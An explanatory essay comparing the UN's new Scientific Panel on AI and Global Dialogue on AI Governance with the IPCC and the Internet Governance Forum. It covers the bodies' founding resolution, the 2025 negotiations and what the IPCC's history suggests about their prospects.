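# What earlier UN summit bodies suggest about the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

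## The two UN bodies on AI and the question about their future

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI. Governments had promised both bodies eleven months earlier at a summit in New York.

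People who discuss the two bodies tend to compare them to two older ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes the reports that climate diplomacy draws on. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) holds an open yearly meeting on internet policy and adopts no binding decisions. It is not yet clear whether the AI bodies will come to resemble either one. The Assembly may use its high-level review of the summit's digital agreement (the 2027 review) to decide whether they continue.

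### What a summit can promise

At a UN summit, heads of state and government adopt an outcome document that their diplomats have negotiated beforehand. The Summit of the Future, held on 22 and 23 September 2024, adopted the Pact for the Future, which has two annexes. One of them, the Global Digital Compact, covers digital matters from internet access to AI.

Namibia's president said the negotiations took 18 months, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). Governments had repeatedly objected to drafts, and Russia proposed a last-minute amendment. Russia lost the vote 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Adoption without a vote shows that no government insisted on one, but not that governments were enthusiastic about the Pact.

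Neither the Pact nor the Compact is binding, as Davies notes in *What is the UN's Global Digital Compact and what does it mean* (2024). Under Article 10 of the UN's founding treaty, the Charter (United Nations, *Chapter IV*), the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states. It cannot legislate for them, and the Institute of International Law (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, has endorsed this reading. A government that ignores a promise in the Compact therefore breaks no law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* attributes the lack of obligation in many UN texts to the vague terms used to reach consensus, but holds that precise recommendations can have an effect without legal force.

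The Assembly has much firmer control over the UN itself. Article 22 of the Charter allows it to create whatever subsidiary organs it thinks necessary, and Article 17 gives it control of the UN budget. The Assembly can therefore keep a summit promise to found a body by passing one further resolution, whereas a promise to share computing power depends on what each government does at home.

Leaders agreed at the 2005 World Summit to create the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on recovery after wars. That December, the General Assembly and the Security Council acted together to carry out the decision, according to the United Nations' *Article 22*, a legal study of the Assembly's practice. A "summit-created body" is any standing UN body, forum or report series that governments agreed to create in the outcome text of a summit.

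The Assembly can also undo such arrangements. In March 2006 it voted 170 to 4, with the United States opposed, to replace the Commission on Human Rights with the Human Rights Council. It abolished the UN Administrative Tribunal at the end of 2009, after designing a new system of staff courts. An Assembly resolution can therefore create a body without a major power's consent, and a later resolution can end it.

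### From an expert proposal to a founding resolution

The AI bodies also grew out of a group of experts. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. The UN chose 39 members from 33 countries out of over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from government, business and civil society and served in a personal capacity.

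*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, based much of its case on which countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G20's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. On this argument, a UN body would at least let every country take part.

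Seven recommendations followed, and the first two were a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The panel would start with 30 to 50 members and run for an initial three to five years. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with quarterly digests on uses of AI for development and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged. The dialogue would meet twice a year on the margins of existing UN meetings. Governments could use it to voluntarily tell one another about AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity.

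The Advisory Body compared the relationship between the panel and the dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference, where governments negotiate. But it wrote that while existing scientific bodies could provide inspiration, none was perfectly suited to AI and they "should not be replicated directly".

Minkara (2026), of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, but the timing suggests a looser connection. The final report appeared in September 2024, the month of the summit, when diplomats had been negotiating the summit texts for well over a year. Any influence the experts had on the wording probably came through their consultations and their interim report, which they finished within two months of starting.

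Governments adopted only some of the proposals. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, they committed to establishing the panel and starting the dialogue. They asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing instead of creating the proposed global fund for AI. They also called on existing standards organisations to collaborate, rather than setting up a new exchange for AI standards.

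Even the two firm promises were only a sentence long each, and neither specified a size, a term of office or a budget. Governments left those details to further negotiations led by two diplomats, called co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

These talks lasted into the summer of 2025. The draft of 17 July was the fourth revision (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025). On 26 August the Assembly adopted the final text by consensus as resolution 79/325, the founding resolution (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

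The resolution keeps the design that the Advisory Body's experts proposed but reduces the activity. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs if it sees a need for them. The Dialogue meets once a year, and its list of subjects no longer includes the sharing of incidents. The Advisory Body would have had the Secretary-General review any extension of the Panel's life, but governments reserved that decision for the Assembly.

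### The Panel, the Dialogue and their two models

The Panel produces scientific assessments, reports in which experts weigh existing research for policymakers but do no new research. Its members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute that tracks UN negotiations, reported that the Assembly appointed the first 40 members from a list Guterres recommended after an open call, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

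The Dialogue is open to all member states and also admits companies, researchers and civil society. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's regular output is a summary written by its two co-chairs, which governments neither negotiate nor adopt.

The IPCC dates from 1988. Its experts synthesise the published science of climate change every five to seven years. Governments request the reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) explains that government representatives work with the experts on the summary. The content is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

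The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, whose second part took place in Tunis in 2005. At the forum, governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy on an equal footing. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain names, describes it as a place for informal understanding with no formal power to make decisions. The IGF says that host countries pay most of the cost of each annual meeting and that donations to a trust fund pay for the secretariat.

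A summit created the IGF, but two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC, which no summit text had promised. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988) "endorses the action" of the two agencies after the fact.

The Panel is usually compared with the IPCC, which was created by two existing agencies rather than by a summit. The comparison still has some use, because the IPCC is the best-known scientific panel whose reports governments act on. But the IPCC cannot be counted as a success when estimating how often summit-created bodies gain that sort of influence. And if its origins in two working agencies helped it, we cannot assume that the Panel has the same advantage.

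### What would count as each outcome

The question "Will it be another IPCC?" can't be answered until someone specifies what they would expect to see if it were. The two AI bodies also need separate criteria, because a group of experts and a yearly meeting can develop differently.

| Outcome | What would happen to the Panel | What would happen to the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC-like | Governments adopt a text that accepts its findings as their own, and a negotiation starts from them | Governments use the meetings to prepare or conduct negotiations that start from the Panel's findings |
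| IGF-like | It reports every year to an open discussion, on voluntary money, and no negotiation builds on the reports | It meets yearly beyond the 2027 review, stays open to non-governments, produces no negotiated text and runs on voluntary money |
| Neither: lapse | The Assembly ends its mandate, or appoints no new members when the first term expires | The yearly meetings stop |
| Neither: absorption | Another body takes over the assessments | It becomes a session of some other conference |
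| Neither: replacement | The Assembly founds a successor with a different mandate | The Assembly founds a successor with a different mandate |
| Neither: mixed form | It shows some marks of the IPCC and some of the IGF | It shows some marks of the IPCC and some of the IGF |

The IPCC-like row is deliberately demanding and is modeled on what happened in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. The Assembly noted the findings and decided to open negotiations for a climate convention, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2024). The decision to negotiate set the climate report apart, because the Assembly routinely takes note of reports, including one on the sources and effects of radiation from the UN's scientific committee on that subject. A resolution that only welcomes the Panel's work, however warmly, should therefore not count as IPCC-like.

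Getting governments to accept the Panel's findings is a further difficulty. Governments are members of the IPCC and help settle its summary, so they have already endorsed the findings when negotiations begin. The Panel has no government members, so governments would have to accept its findings later and from outside, for example through an Assembly resolution that restates a finding as agreed fact.

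Two of the IGF's marks, voluntary funding and the absence of a negotiated text, also need care. The forum has run on voluntary money so far, but that may change. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, from December 2025, made the IGF permanent and invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund it sustainably. The Dialogue, for its part, could produce a negotiated text as early as 2027. The co-chairs of its second meeting are to lead consultations among governments on "common understandings", agreed points about the priorities for governing AI. If governments agree on some, the Dialogue will have produced something that the IGF by design does not. If those points draw nothing from the Panel's findings, the result would be a mixed form.

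The Compact includes an example of absorption. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose a new digital office that would incorporate the activities and resources of his existing technology envoy's office. The envoy's office would no longer exist separately, but its work would continue within the larger office.

The marks for survival and influence also need dates. The 2027 review is the natural first check on survival. February 2029, when the first members' term ends, is a fairer time to check influence. The Panel will have had three years to work by then, and the IPCC took two years to get from its founding to the opening of treaty talks. If the Panel has achieved nothing comparable by that date, it could still gain influence later, but the forecast for its influence should be lowered.

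### How far precedent can guide a forecast

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. The founding texts of the AI bodies, the IPCC and the IGF show what each body may do, but little about what governments let it do in practice. Learning that requires case histories of how the IPCC gained its standing, what happened to the scientific assessments that UN summits created, and how the IGF has lasted. Counts across large numbers of international organisations give a base rate, which is how often an outcome such as survival or replacement occurred in comparable past cases. Expert panels and forums on AI that other summits set up are closer in subject, but they are young. The two UN bodies' own first year provides the most direct evidence, but that evidence is also the most limited.

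Base rates from small groups are imprecise. If two of ten comparable past bodies had become influential, the observed rate would be 20 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 percent to 56 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the ten cases as independent. UN bodies share the same member governments and often the same budget troubles, so one bad decade can cause several of them to fail together.

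The success rate also depends heavily on which cases go into the group. Adding the IPCC to a short list of scientific panels raises the rate sharply. A list of famous examples will contain too few failures, because the bodies that come readily to mind are mostly the ones that lasted.

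## What the founding texts of the AI bodies, the IPCC and the IGF say

The founding texts are all short. The UN General Assembly resolution that founded both AI bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), is four pages long. The IPCC began with a brief decision by the World Meteorological Organization's executive council, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988). That December the UN General Assembly added a list of tasks in resolution 43/53. The IGF's mandate takes up paragraphs 72 to 78 of the Tunis Agenda, an outcome text of the 2005 summit.

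The table compares these texts. "No rule" means that the founding text leaves the matter open.

| Question | Panel | Dialogue | IPCC (1988 texts) | IGF (2005 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members? | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call; the Assembly appoints them | No members; the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs per meeting | Each government picks its own representative | No members; the Secretary-General convenes the forum and invites all stakeholders |
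| Who approves the text? | No rule | The co-chairs write the summary; governments are to agree on the common understandings | No rule | No rule; the forum publishes its proceedings |
| May it make recommendations? | No, its report must be "non-prescriptive" | No rule | Yes, including elements of a climate treaty | Yes, on emerging issues |
| Who writes the procedures? | No rule, apart from a few on officers and working groups | The resolution sets the format; the co-chairs choose the main topics | No rule | The Secretary-General examines options for convening it |
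| Who pays? | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | The same | No budget; the Assembly urges governments to support climate work in general | "Any appropriate resources" from interested parties |
| How often does it report? | Yearly, with up to two updates a year to the Assembly | Yearly | No fixed interval | It meets "periodically, as required" |
| When do governments review it? | The Assembly may decide on its continuation at the 2027 review | The same | No date | Within five years |

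As the row on recommendations shows, the IPCC and the IGF were given more room to make recommendations than their reputations suggest. The IPCC is known for not prescribing policy, but in 1988 the WMO's council gave it the task of "formulating realistic response strategies", and the Assembly asked for recommendations on five subjects, including the content of a possible climate convention. The IGF is known for talking without deciding, but it may make recommendations on emerging issues "where appropriate". Of the three bodies, only the AI Panel was instructed from the start not to prescribe policy.

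The Assembly's 1988 request also meant that climate scientists were writing for a body that had asked for their work. According to a list of decisions compiled by the IPCC (2007), the WMO's council then asked in 1989 for an interim report by September 1990, in time for a world climate conference that November. The AI Panel instead presents its report to a meeting of at most two days. The closest the founding resolution comes to providing for a negotiation is paragraph 8, under which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on common understandings. The co-chairs must take account of earlier Dialogue summaries and of contributions from other stakeholders. That list does not include the Panel's reports, although they could still reach the consultations through the summaries.

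The WMO's council also wanted governments to send people as senior as possible to the IPCC. The AI Panel has no seats for governments.

Oweke (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, considers the lack of procedures a serious gap. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that governments could not agree on operating principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves.

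The IPCC had the same gap at first. It finished its first assessment in August 1990 and adopted its first set of principles only in 1991, according to IPCC (2026). The assessment led to treaty talks even without those rules. But the IPCC's member governments wrote its rules and could give themselves a role in the reports, while the Panel's experts write their own and have little reason to give governments one.

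### Whether the bodies lapse if the 2027 review decides nothing

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets annually alongside existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. Paragraph 6 sets the location of only two meetings. The first was alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, and the second is to be alongside a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027. Under paragraph 12, the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" by the Assembly at the 2027 review.

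If the review ends without a decision, the more natural reading is that both bodies continue. Governments set no end date for them and wrote "annually" without limiting the number of years. Paragraph 12 permits a decision but does not require one, and the two places named in paragraph 6 apply only "initially". The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel calls it a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the temporary Advisory Body that proposed it.

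A government that wanted to end the bodies could reply that it would be odd to decide on "continuation" if it were automatic. The IGF's history partly supports this reply. The Tunis Agenda also set no expiry date and called only for an examination of whether the forum should continue, yet the Assembly passed resolutions renewing it in 2010 and 2015. The Assembly would settle a dispute over the AI bodies by vote, since it interprets its own resolutions and no court would rule on the matter.

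The terms of all 40 Panel members end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution has no clause on renewing them. Without members, the Panel would still exist but would produce nothing. To replace the members, the Secretary-General would have to hold another open call and the Assembly would have to appoint another list. The first call opened on 25 September 2025, and the Assembly appointed the members about twenty weeks later, on 12 February 2026. At the same pace, the next call would have to open in late September 2028.

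The Panel could therefore lapse without any government voting to close it, simply because the Secretary-General was slow or there was a dispute over candidates. Even if the handover happened on time, all the members would be new unless the Assembly reappointed some of them, and if the 2029 Dialogue also took place in July, they would have about five months to write a report. An early draft of the resolution guarded against this with staggered terms that could be renewed once, but governments removed both provisions.

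The Dialogue needs less to continue. Each year the Assembly's president must find two co-chairs, and the UN must find space for it alongside another meeting. If governments follow the alternation in paragraph 5, the 2028 meeting will be in Geneva.

Funding problems could weaken either body well before a legal question arises. Paragraph 10 requires the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so the Assembly created two bodies without adding to the budget. Paragraph 11 invites gifts from governments, foundations and companies, provided the gifts are made public. AI companies may therefore help fund a body that assesses their products, and disclosure is the only safeguard in that paragraph. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a paper from the Washington think tank AEI, notes that the Panel's members are unpaid but that reports still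 cost money.

In 1990 the UN Environment Programme's governing council urged governments to keep up their financial contributions to the IPCC's work. Dependence on voluntary contributions therefore does not by itself make the AI bodies more like the IGF than the IPCC.

### What governments bargained away in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks on the resolution. The main disagreement was over how much say governments should have in the Panel. The Group of 77 (G77), the UN's bloc of developing countries, wanted them to have a great deal. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (February 2025) called for a structure "akin to the IPCC": a plenary of government representatives, a bureau that governments elect, and independent scientists in working groups. The G77 also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly on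 developing countries.

European governments took the opposite position. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Oweke recalls that richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He says the developing countries asked for a "tenuous link" for guidance and a larger part in nominations. A plenary and an elected bureau go well beyond that, so either the developing countries had lowered their demands by the end or Oweke, who had negotiated for them, remembers the demands as milder than they were.

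Three points changed repeatedly between drafts. The details of the 15 May draft come from *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

| Text | Who chooses the experts | What governments would agree on AI governance | The 2027 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Nothing specific | May cover both bodies' structure |
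| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing specific | Must cover both bodies |
| Rev1, 15 May | A committee of 20; a new government plenary elects half, the Secretary-General appoints half | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Must cover both bodies |
| Rev2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a "closed list"; the Assembly appoints | A chapter on AI within the review | Must cover both bodies |
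| Rev3, 24 June | The same, without the word "closed" | A separate resolution before the review | May decide on continuation |
| Rev4, 17 July | The same, without the clause on governments' nominations | A negotiated declaration | May decide on continuation |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with the clause on governments' nominations restored | Common understandings, through consultations | May decide on continuation |

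The proposal for a government plenary lasted less than three weeks. The plenary would have been a subsidiary of the Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. By 4 June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* had dropped the plenary and added the instruction to be "non-prescriptive". A trace of the plenary survives in the provision that the Panel's co-chairs may appear before the full Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", but nothing obliges the Panel to act on those views.

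*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, called the second revision a "clear regression" because governments would have too much control over appointments and outsiders too little access to the Dialogue. It also reported that the G77 and China would not support the draft and wanted member states to have the leading role.

In March, the developing countries rejected the selection committee in another G77 statement because they wanted governments to elect the bureau. The committee was dropped in June, but they did not get the election they wanted. Instead, the Secretary-General gained the power to draw up the list.

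Other functions were dropped with less of a public record. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Panel scan the horizon, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. The final text includes none of these functions and limits the Panel to existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents business, had wanted the zero draft to state clearly that the Panel does no new research. It is unclear whether this request was decisive, since the warnings and horizon scanning were already missing from the zero draft.

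The provision for a text on AI governance changed in every draft from May onwards. Developing countries wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared frameworks. ICC feared that participants would haggle over wording, and Global Partners Digital opposed outcomes negotiated purely between states. The fourth revision, published by the United Nations in July, still provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. Six weeks later, this had become consultations on common understandings. Governments are still supposed to "agree" on these understandings, but the resolution does not provide for anyone to adopt them.

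The review clause changed in developing countries' favour. In March they had opposed any high-level review of either body, and from the third revision onwards the text no longer required the Assembly to hold one. On the day of adoption, the G77 said it had pressed for participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity, among other things. It had won part of each. The most likely bargain was that richer countries got an independent Panel and developing countries got a somewhat more governmental Dialogue that is harder to close.

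### A council that could amend the report

During the talks, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed an alternative design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A council of 40 member states, elected by the Assembly for three years, would replace the zero draft's 40 individual advisers, and a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. The proposal would bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the committee, whereas the resolution only requires Panel members to disclose their interests.

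The council would approve the experts and then the report. It would aim for consensus, but two-thirds of its members could approve the report if consensus failed. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds voted to change it, with a separate vote on each amendment. Morse and colleagues borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board approves safety standards, and from treaty law, which lets states enter reservations to single paragraphs. They argue that a yearly report leaves no time to reach consensus as the IPCC does.

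On a council of 40, two-thirds means 27 votes. No single government could hold up a sentence, which is an advantage for a yearly report. But 14 governments could withhold approval from the whole report, and the proposal has no fallback if they do. And 27 governments could rewrite a finding against the advice of every scientist on the committee.

Those 27 could all come from the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries in a UN with 193 members. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc would hold about 28 seats, just enough to amend the report on its own. Morse and colleagues would try to ensure seats for the leading AI countries, and the bloc does not always vote together. Even so, its potential voting power may help explain why governments that opposed any channel of influence would have found this one hard to accept. The final resolution has no such council.

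### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Scholars often explain the influence of environmental assessments by three qualities. An assessment is credible if readers trust the science, legitimate if governments think the process treated them fairly, and relevant if it answers questions that officials face, early enough for them to act. Steps to improve one quality can damage another. Oweke applies this idea to the Panel, arguing that too much government involvement makes a body lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policy.

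Much of the 2025 bargaining was about what would make the Panel legitimate. The G77 argued in March that political legitimacy required defined roles for member states alongside the scientists. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain said that trust in the Panel's independence, rigour and range of perspectives was essential to its legitimacy and to the wide use of its reports, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Keeping governments out would greatly weaken the Panel's legitimacy on the G77's view, but not on Britain's.

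The InterAcademy Partnership describes how the IPCC's member governments agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders, nominate authors and approve the summaries. This makes the result hard for governments to disown, but the process takes years and exposes the authors to the charge that diplomats edited their work. A plenary on the G77's model would probably also have worked slowly and produced results that governments found hard to disown. The council that Morse and colleagues proposed would be faster, but it would let a majority of governments overrule the experts.

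The Panel gives up government endorsement to gain speed and independence. It can publish every year, and diplomats cannot delete sentences from its reports. The IGF does not produce assessments, so the theory fits it only loosely. Its openness gives many groups a reason to regard it as fair, but officials do not have to wait for its conclusions before acting.

The theory is useful for forecasting only if its predictions are stated beforehand, because after the fact anyone can say that a successful panel had balanced the three qualities and a failed one had not. For the Panel, it implies that reports will be timely, that there will be fairly little criticism that governments interfered with them, and that governments will be reluctant to treat the findings as their own. If the Assembly restated the Panel's findings as agreed fact before 2029, the theory would be wrong about how much government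 ownership of the findings matters.

### Where practice has departed from the texts

The IPCC's founding decisions in 1988 suggested that it would recommend policies, since one of its first three working groups was set up to formulate response strategies. Under its later principles, however, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". The 1988 texts also do not mention government approval of reports. Member governments later added line-by-line approval, the IPCC's best-known feature, under terms that the IPCC itself has described as broad.

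The IPCC's parent agencies also changed its tasks repeatedly. In 1990 and 1991 they directed it to support the treaty negotiations, and in 1992, after governments had adopted the climate convention, to provide assessments in support of the convention. The AI Panel's terms could change in the same way at the 2027 review, so the present text limits the Panel's current work more than its future role.

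The IGF departed from its founding text in the opposite direction. It has had the power to make recommendations since 2005, but it is known for discussion. The clause on its continuation could have ended it within five years, but instead became the first step towards making it permanent.

The AI bodies have already begun to depart from what governments wanted when they negotiated the founding text. The zero draft named the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) to run the secretariat. The second revision removed all three names, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. Oweke explains that governments did not want the digital office to do the work and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. By 2026, however, the digital office was coordinating the secretariat, with staff from the ITU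 and UNESCO.

Early warning, which governments left out of the resolution, has also come back. The UN's FAQ describes the Panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine". The Panel may write thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, so it can use one to issue a warning without any government's permission.

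## How the IPCC gained influence and what it costs

The IPCC works in assessment cycles. In each cycle, three working groups of scientists write one report each, covering the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and how to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines the three. Governments take part in almost every step, and people often explain the IPCC's influence by saying that this involvement makes its findings hard for governments to dispute. If that is right, the AI Panel, which has no government members, starts at a disadvantage.

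### One assessment cycle, step by step

The rulebook that governments last amended in 2013, IPCC (2013), takes a report through roughly these steps:

1. Experts hold a scoping meeting and draft an outline. A plenary of all member governments then decides whether to have the report at all, and agrees its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, whose members governments elect, chooses among them and may add others. Chapter teams should normally include two or more people from developing countries.
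3. The authors write a first draft from existing research, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers.
6. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters behind it.

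Governments approve a summary by discussing and agreeing on every line, but they accept a chapter by confirming only that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its wording. Authors may still have to change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), a study based partly on interviews with participants, reports that the approval session lasts about five days. Delegates go through a summary of some 30 pages, condensed from a report of more than 1,000, one section at a time on a screen. They propose changes, and the authors judge whether each one still fits the underlying report. A delegate who wants different wording therefore has to find support for it in the chapters or in the rules of procedure. Even so, sentences become vaguer, and some are deleted.

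### Why approval ties governments to the findings

Governments decide by consensus, so any delegation present can hold up a sentence. Every delegation there has either supported each surviving sentence or let it pass. If a diplomat later disputes one in climate negotiations, others can point out that the diplomat's own government agreed to it.

Preparing for the session also makes governments study the science. Hughes describes well-resourced governments gathering comments from several ministries and outside experts before they settle on a national position. Many of the officials who comment on the summary also take part in climate negotiations, so they already know the findings when they negotiate.

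The first "global stocktake", a five-yearly check of collective progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement, ended in 2023 and provides some evidence that this works. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, described its workshops in a *Q&A* by the news site Carbon Brief on the dispute over the next reports. He said IPCC scientists had pushed back on governments' arguments and were able to "anchor the fact that the world hasn't done enough". This is one participant's account, and Hare strongly supports the IPCC.

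Approval ties governments to the text only partly. The IPCC's 1991 principles let governments that could not agree have their differing views recorded. Hughes also finds that governments quote selectively from the approved text to support their own negotiating positions.

### How far the 1990 report shaped the 1992 convention

The best evidence of the IPCC's influence is that the UN General Assembly opened treaty talks within months of the panel's first report, and governments adopted the climate convention in May 1992.

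The sequence suggests that the report had influence but doesn't prove it, because governments already had a treaty in mind when the Assembly asked for elements of a convention in 1988, before they had the report. The convention they adopted commits them to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that avoids "dangerous" interference with the climate, but does not specify that level. Legally binding targets for developed countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

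Governments also challenged what the scientists told them. At the final meeting in Sweden, according to Hughes, they rejected the overall summary by the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin. The United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted possible benefits to farming mentioned, and Brazil brought a new study that disputed the figures on deforestation. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, after delegates had gathered on the podium and shouted at one another. By then they had pieced together a text from long extracts of the physical science summary and a few of the less contentious conclusions from the other two groups.

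The physical science summary had been easier to agree on. Delegates from 35 countries reviewed it with its authors at a three-day meeting that participants remembered as friendly. The IPCC's contribution in 1990 was therefore mostly an agreed description of the problem. It probably helped governments open negotiations when they did, but it did not settle what they would promise.

Governments wrote line-by-line approval into the rules only in 1993, after they had adopted the convention. The IPCC's greatest success therefore came before its best-known procedure was formally in place, although governments had already argued over the text in 1990.

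### A treaty process as a customer

The governments that joined the 1992 UN climate convention meet every year and regularly ask the IPCC for reports on matters they are negotiating. Hughes gives three cases in which a report and a negotiation affected each other.

In 1998 the convention's scientific committee asked for a report on the carbon that forests and soils absorb. Governments had just put controversial provisions on this into the Kyoto Protocol, and the report gave them a method for carrying out decisions they had made for political reasons. In 2007 a table in the fourth assessment proposed how to divide emission cuts between rich and poor countries. Negotiators in Bali discussed it at length and rejected it. After the Paris Agreement named 1.5°C as a limit to aim for, governments invited a special report on it. Few scientists had studied that limit before, but many did afterwards.

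The UN climate negotiations gave IPCC reports a deadline and readers who had to make decisions. They also gave governments a reason to fight over the wording, because a sentence about who had caused past emissions could affect who would have to cut future ones. Hughes finds that IPCC approval sessions have come to resemble the negotiations themselves.

### Longer cycles, weaker sentences and missed errors

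Every completed cycle has taken longer than the one before. The lengths below follow from dates that Carbon Brief compiled.

| Cycle | Began | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
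| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Planned for 2029 | About 6 years |

Approval sessions explain little of this growth, since each lasts two weeks at most. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the Covid-19 pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports.

A more direct drawback of government approval is softer wording. In 2014 governments could not agree on how to group countries when comparing emissions, and with time running out they removed the material from the summary, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. In 2023 delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among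 those that weakened its message. The chapters usually keep what the summary loses, but the authors Hughes interviewed expected only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

Approval also gives more say to governments with larger staffs. In an IPCC survey, about 32 percent of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any drafts in the third and fourth cycles, against 12.5 percent of developed countries. The first figure is based on only 19 replies, and Hughes thinks the true share for developing countries is higher. Authorship is also uneven, with 14 countries supplying 60 percent of the people who drafted summaries in the fifth and sixth cycles. The approval session is therefore developing countries' best chance to challenge a text that others mostly wrote. This helps explain why the G77 wanted a government plenary for the AI Panel.

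Despite this scrutiny, the fourth assessment contained errors. The most notorious was a statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It was in a chapter, and governments do not go through chapters line by line. In 2010, after the press reported the errors, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC says the review led to changes in, among other things, how it prepares reports, treats uncertainty and corrects errors. Governments adopted revised procedures in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011).

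### The dispute over the current timetable

In each of the first six cycles, governments took between 7 and 23 months to agree when the working groups would publish. In the seventh, they have still not agreed after more than 40 months. Dozens of countries want all three reports before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and emissions to come later.

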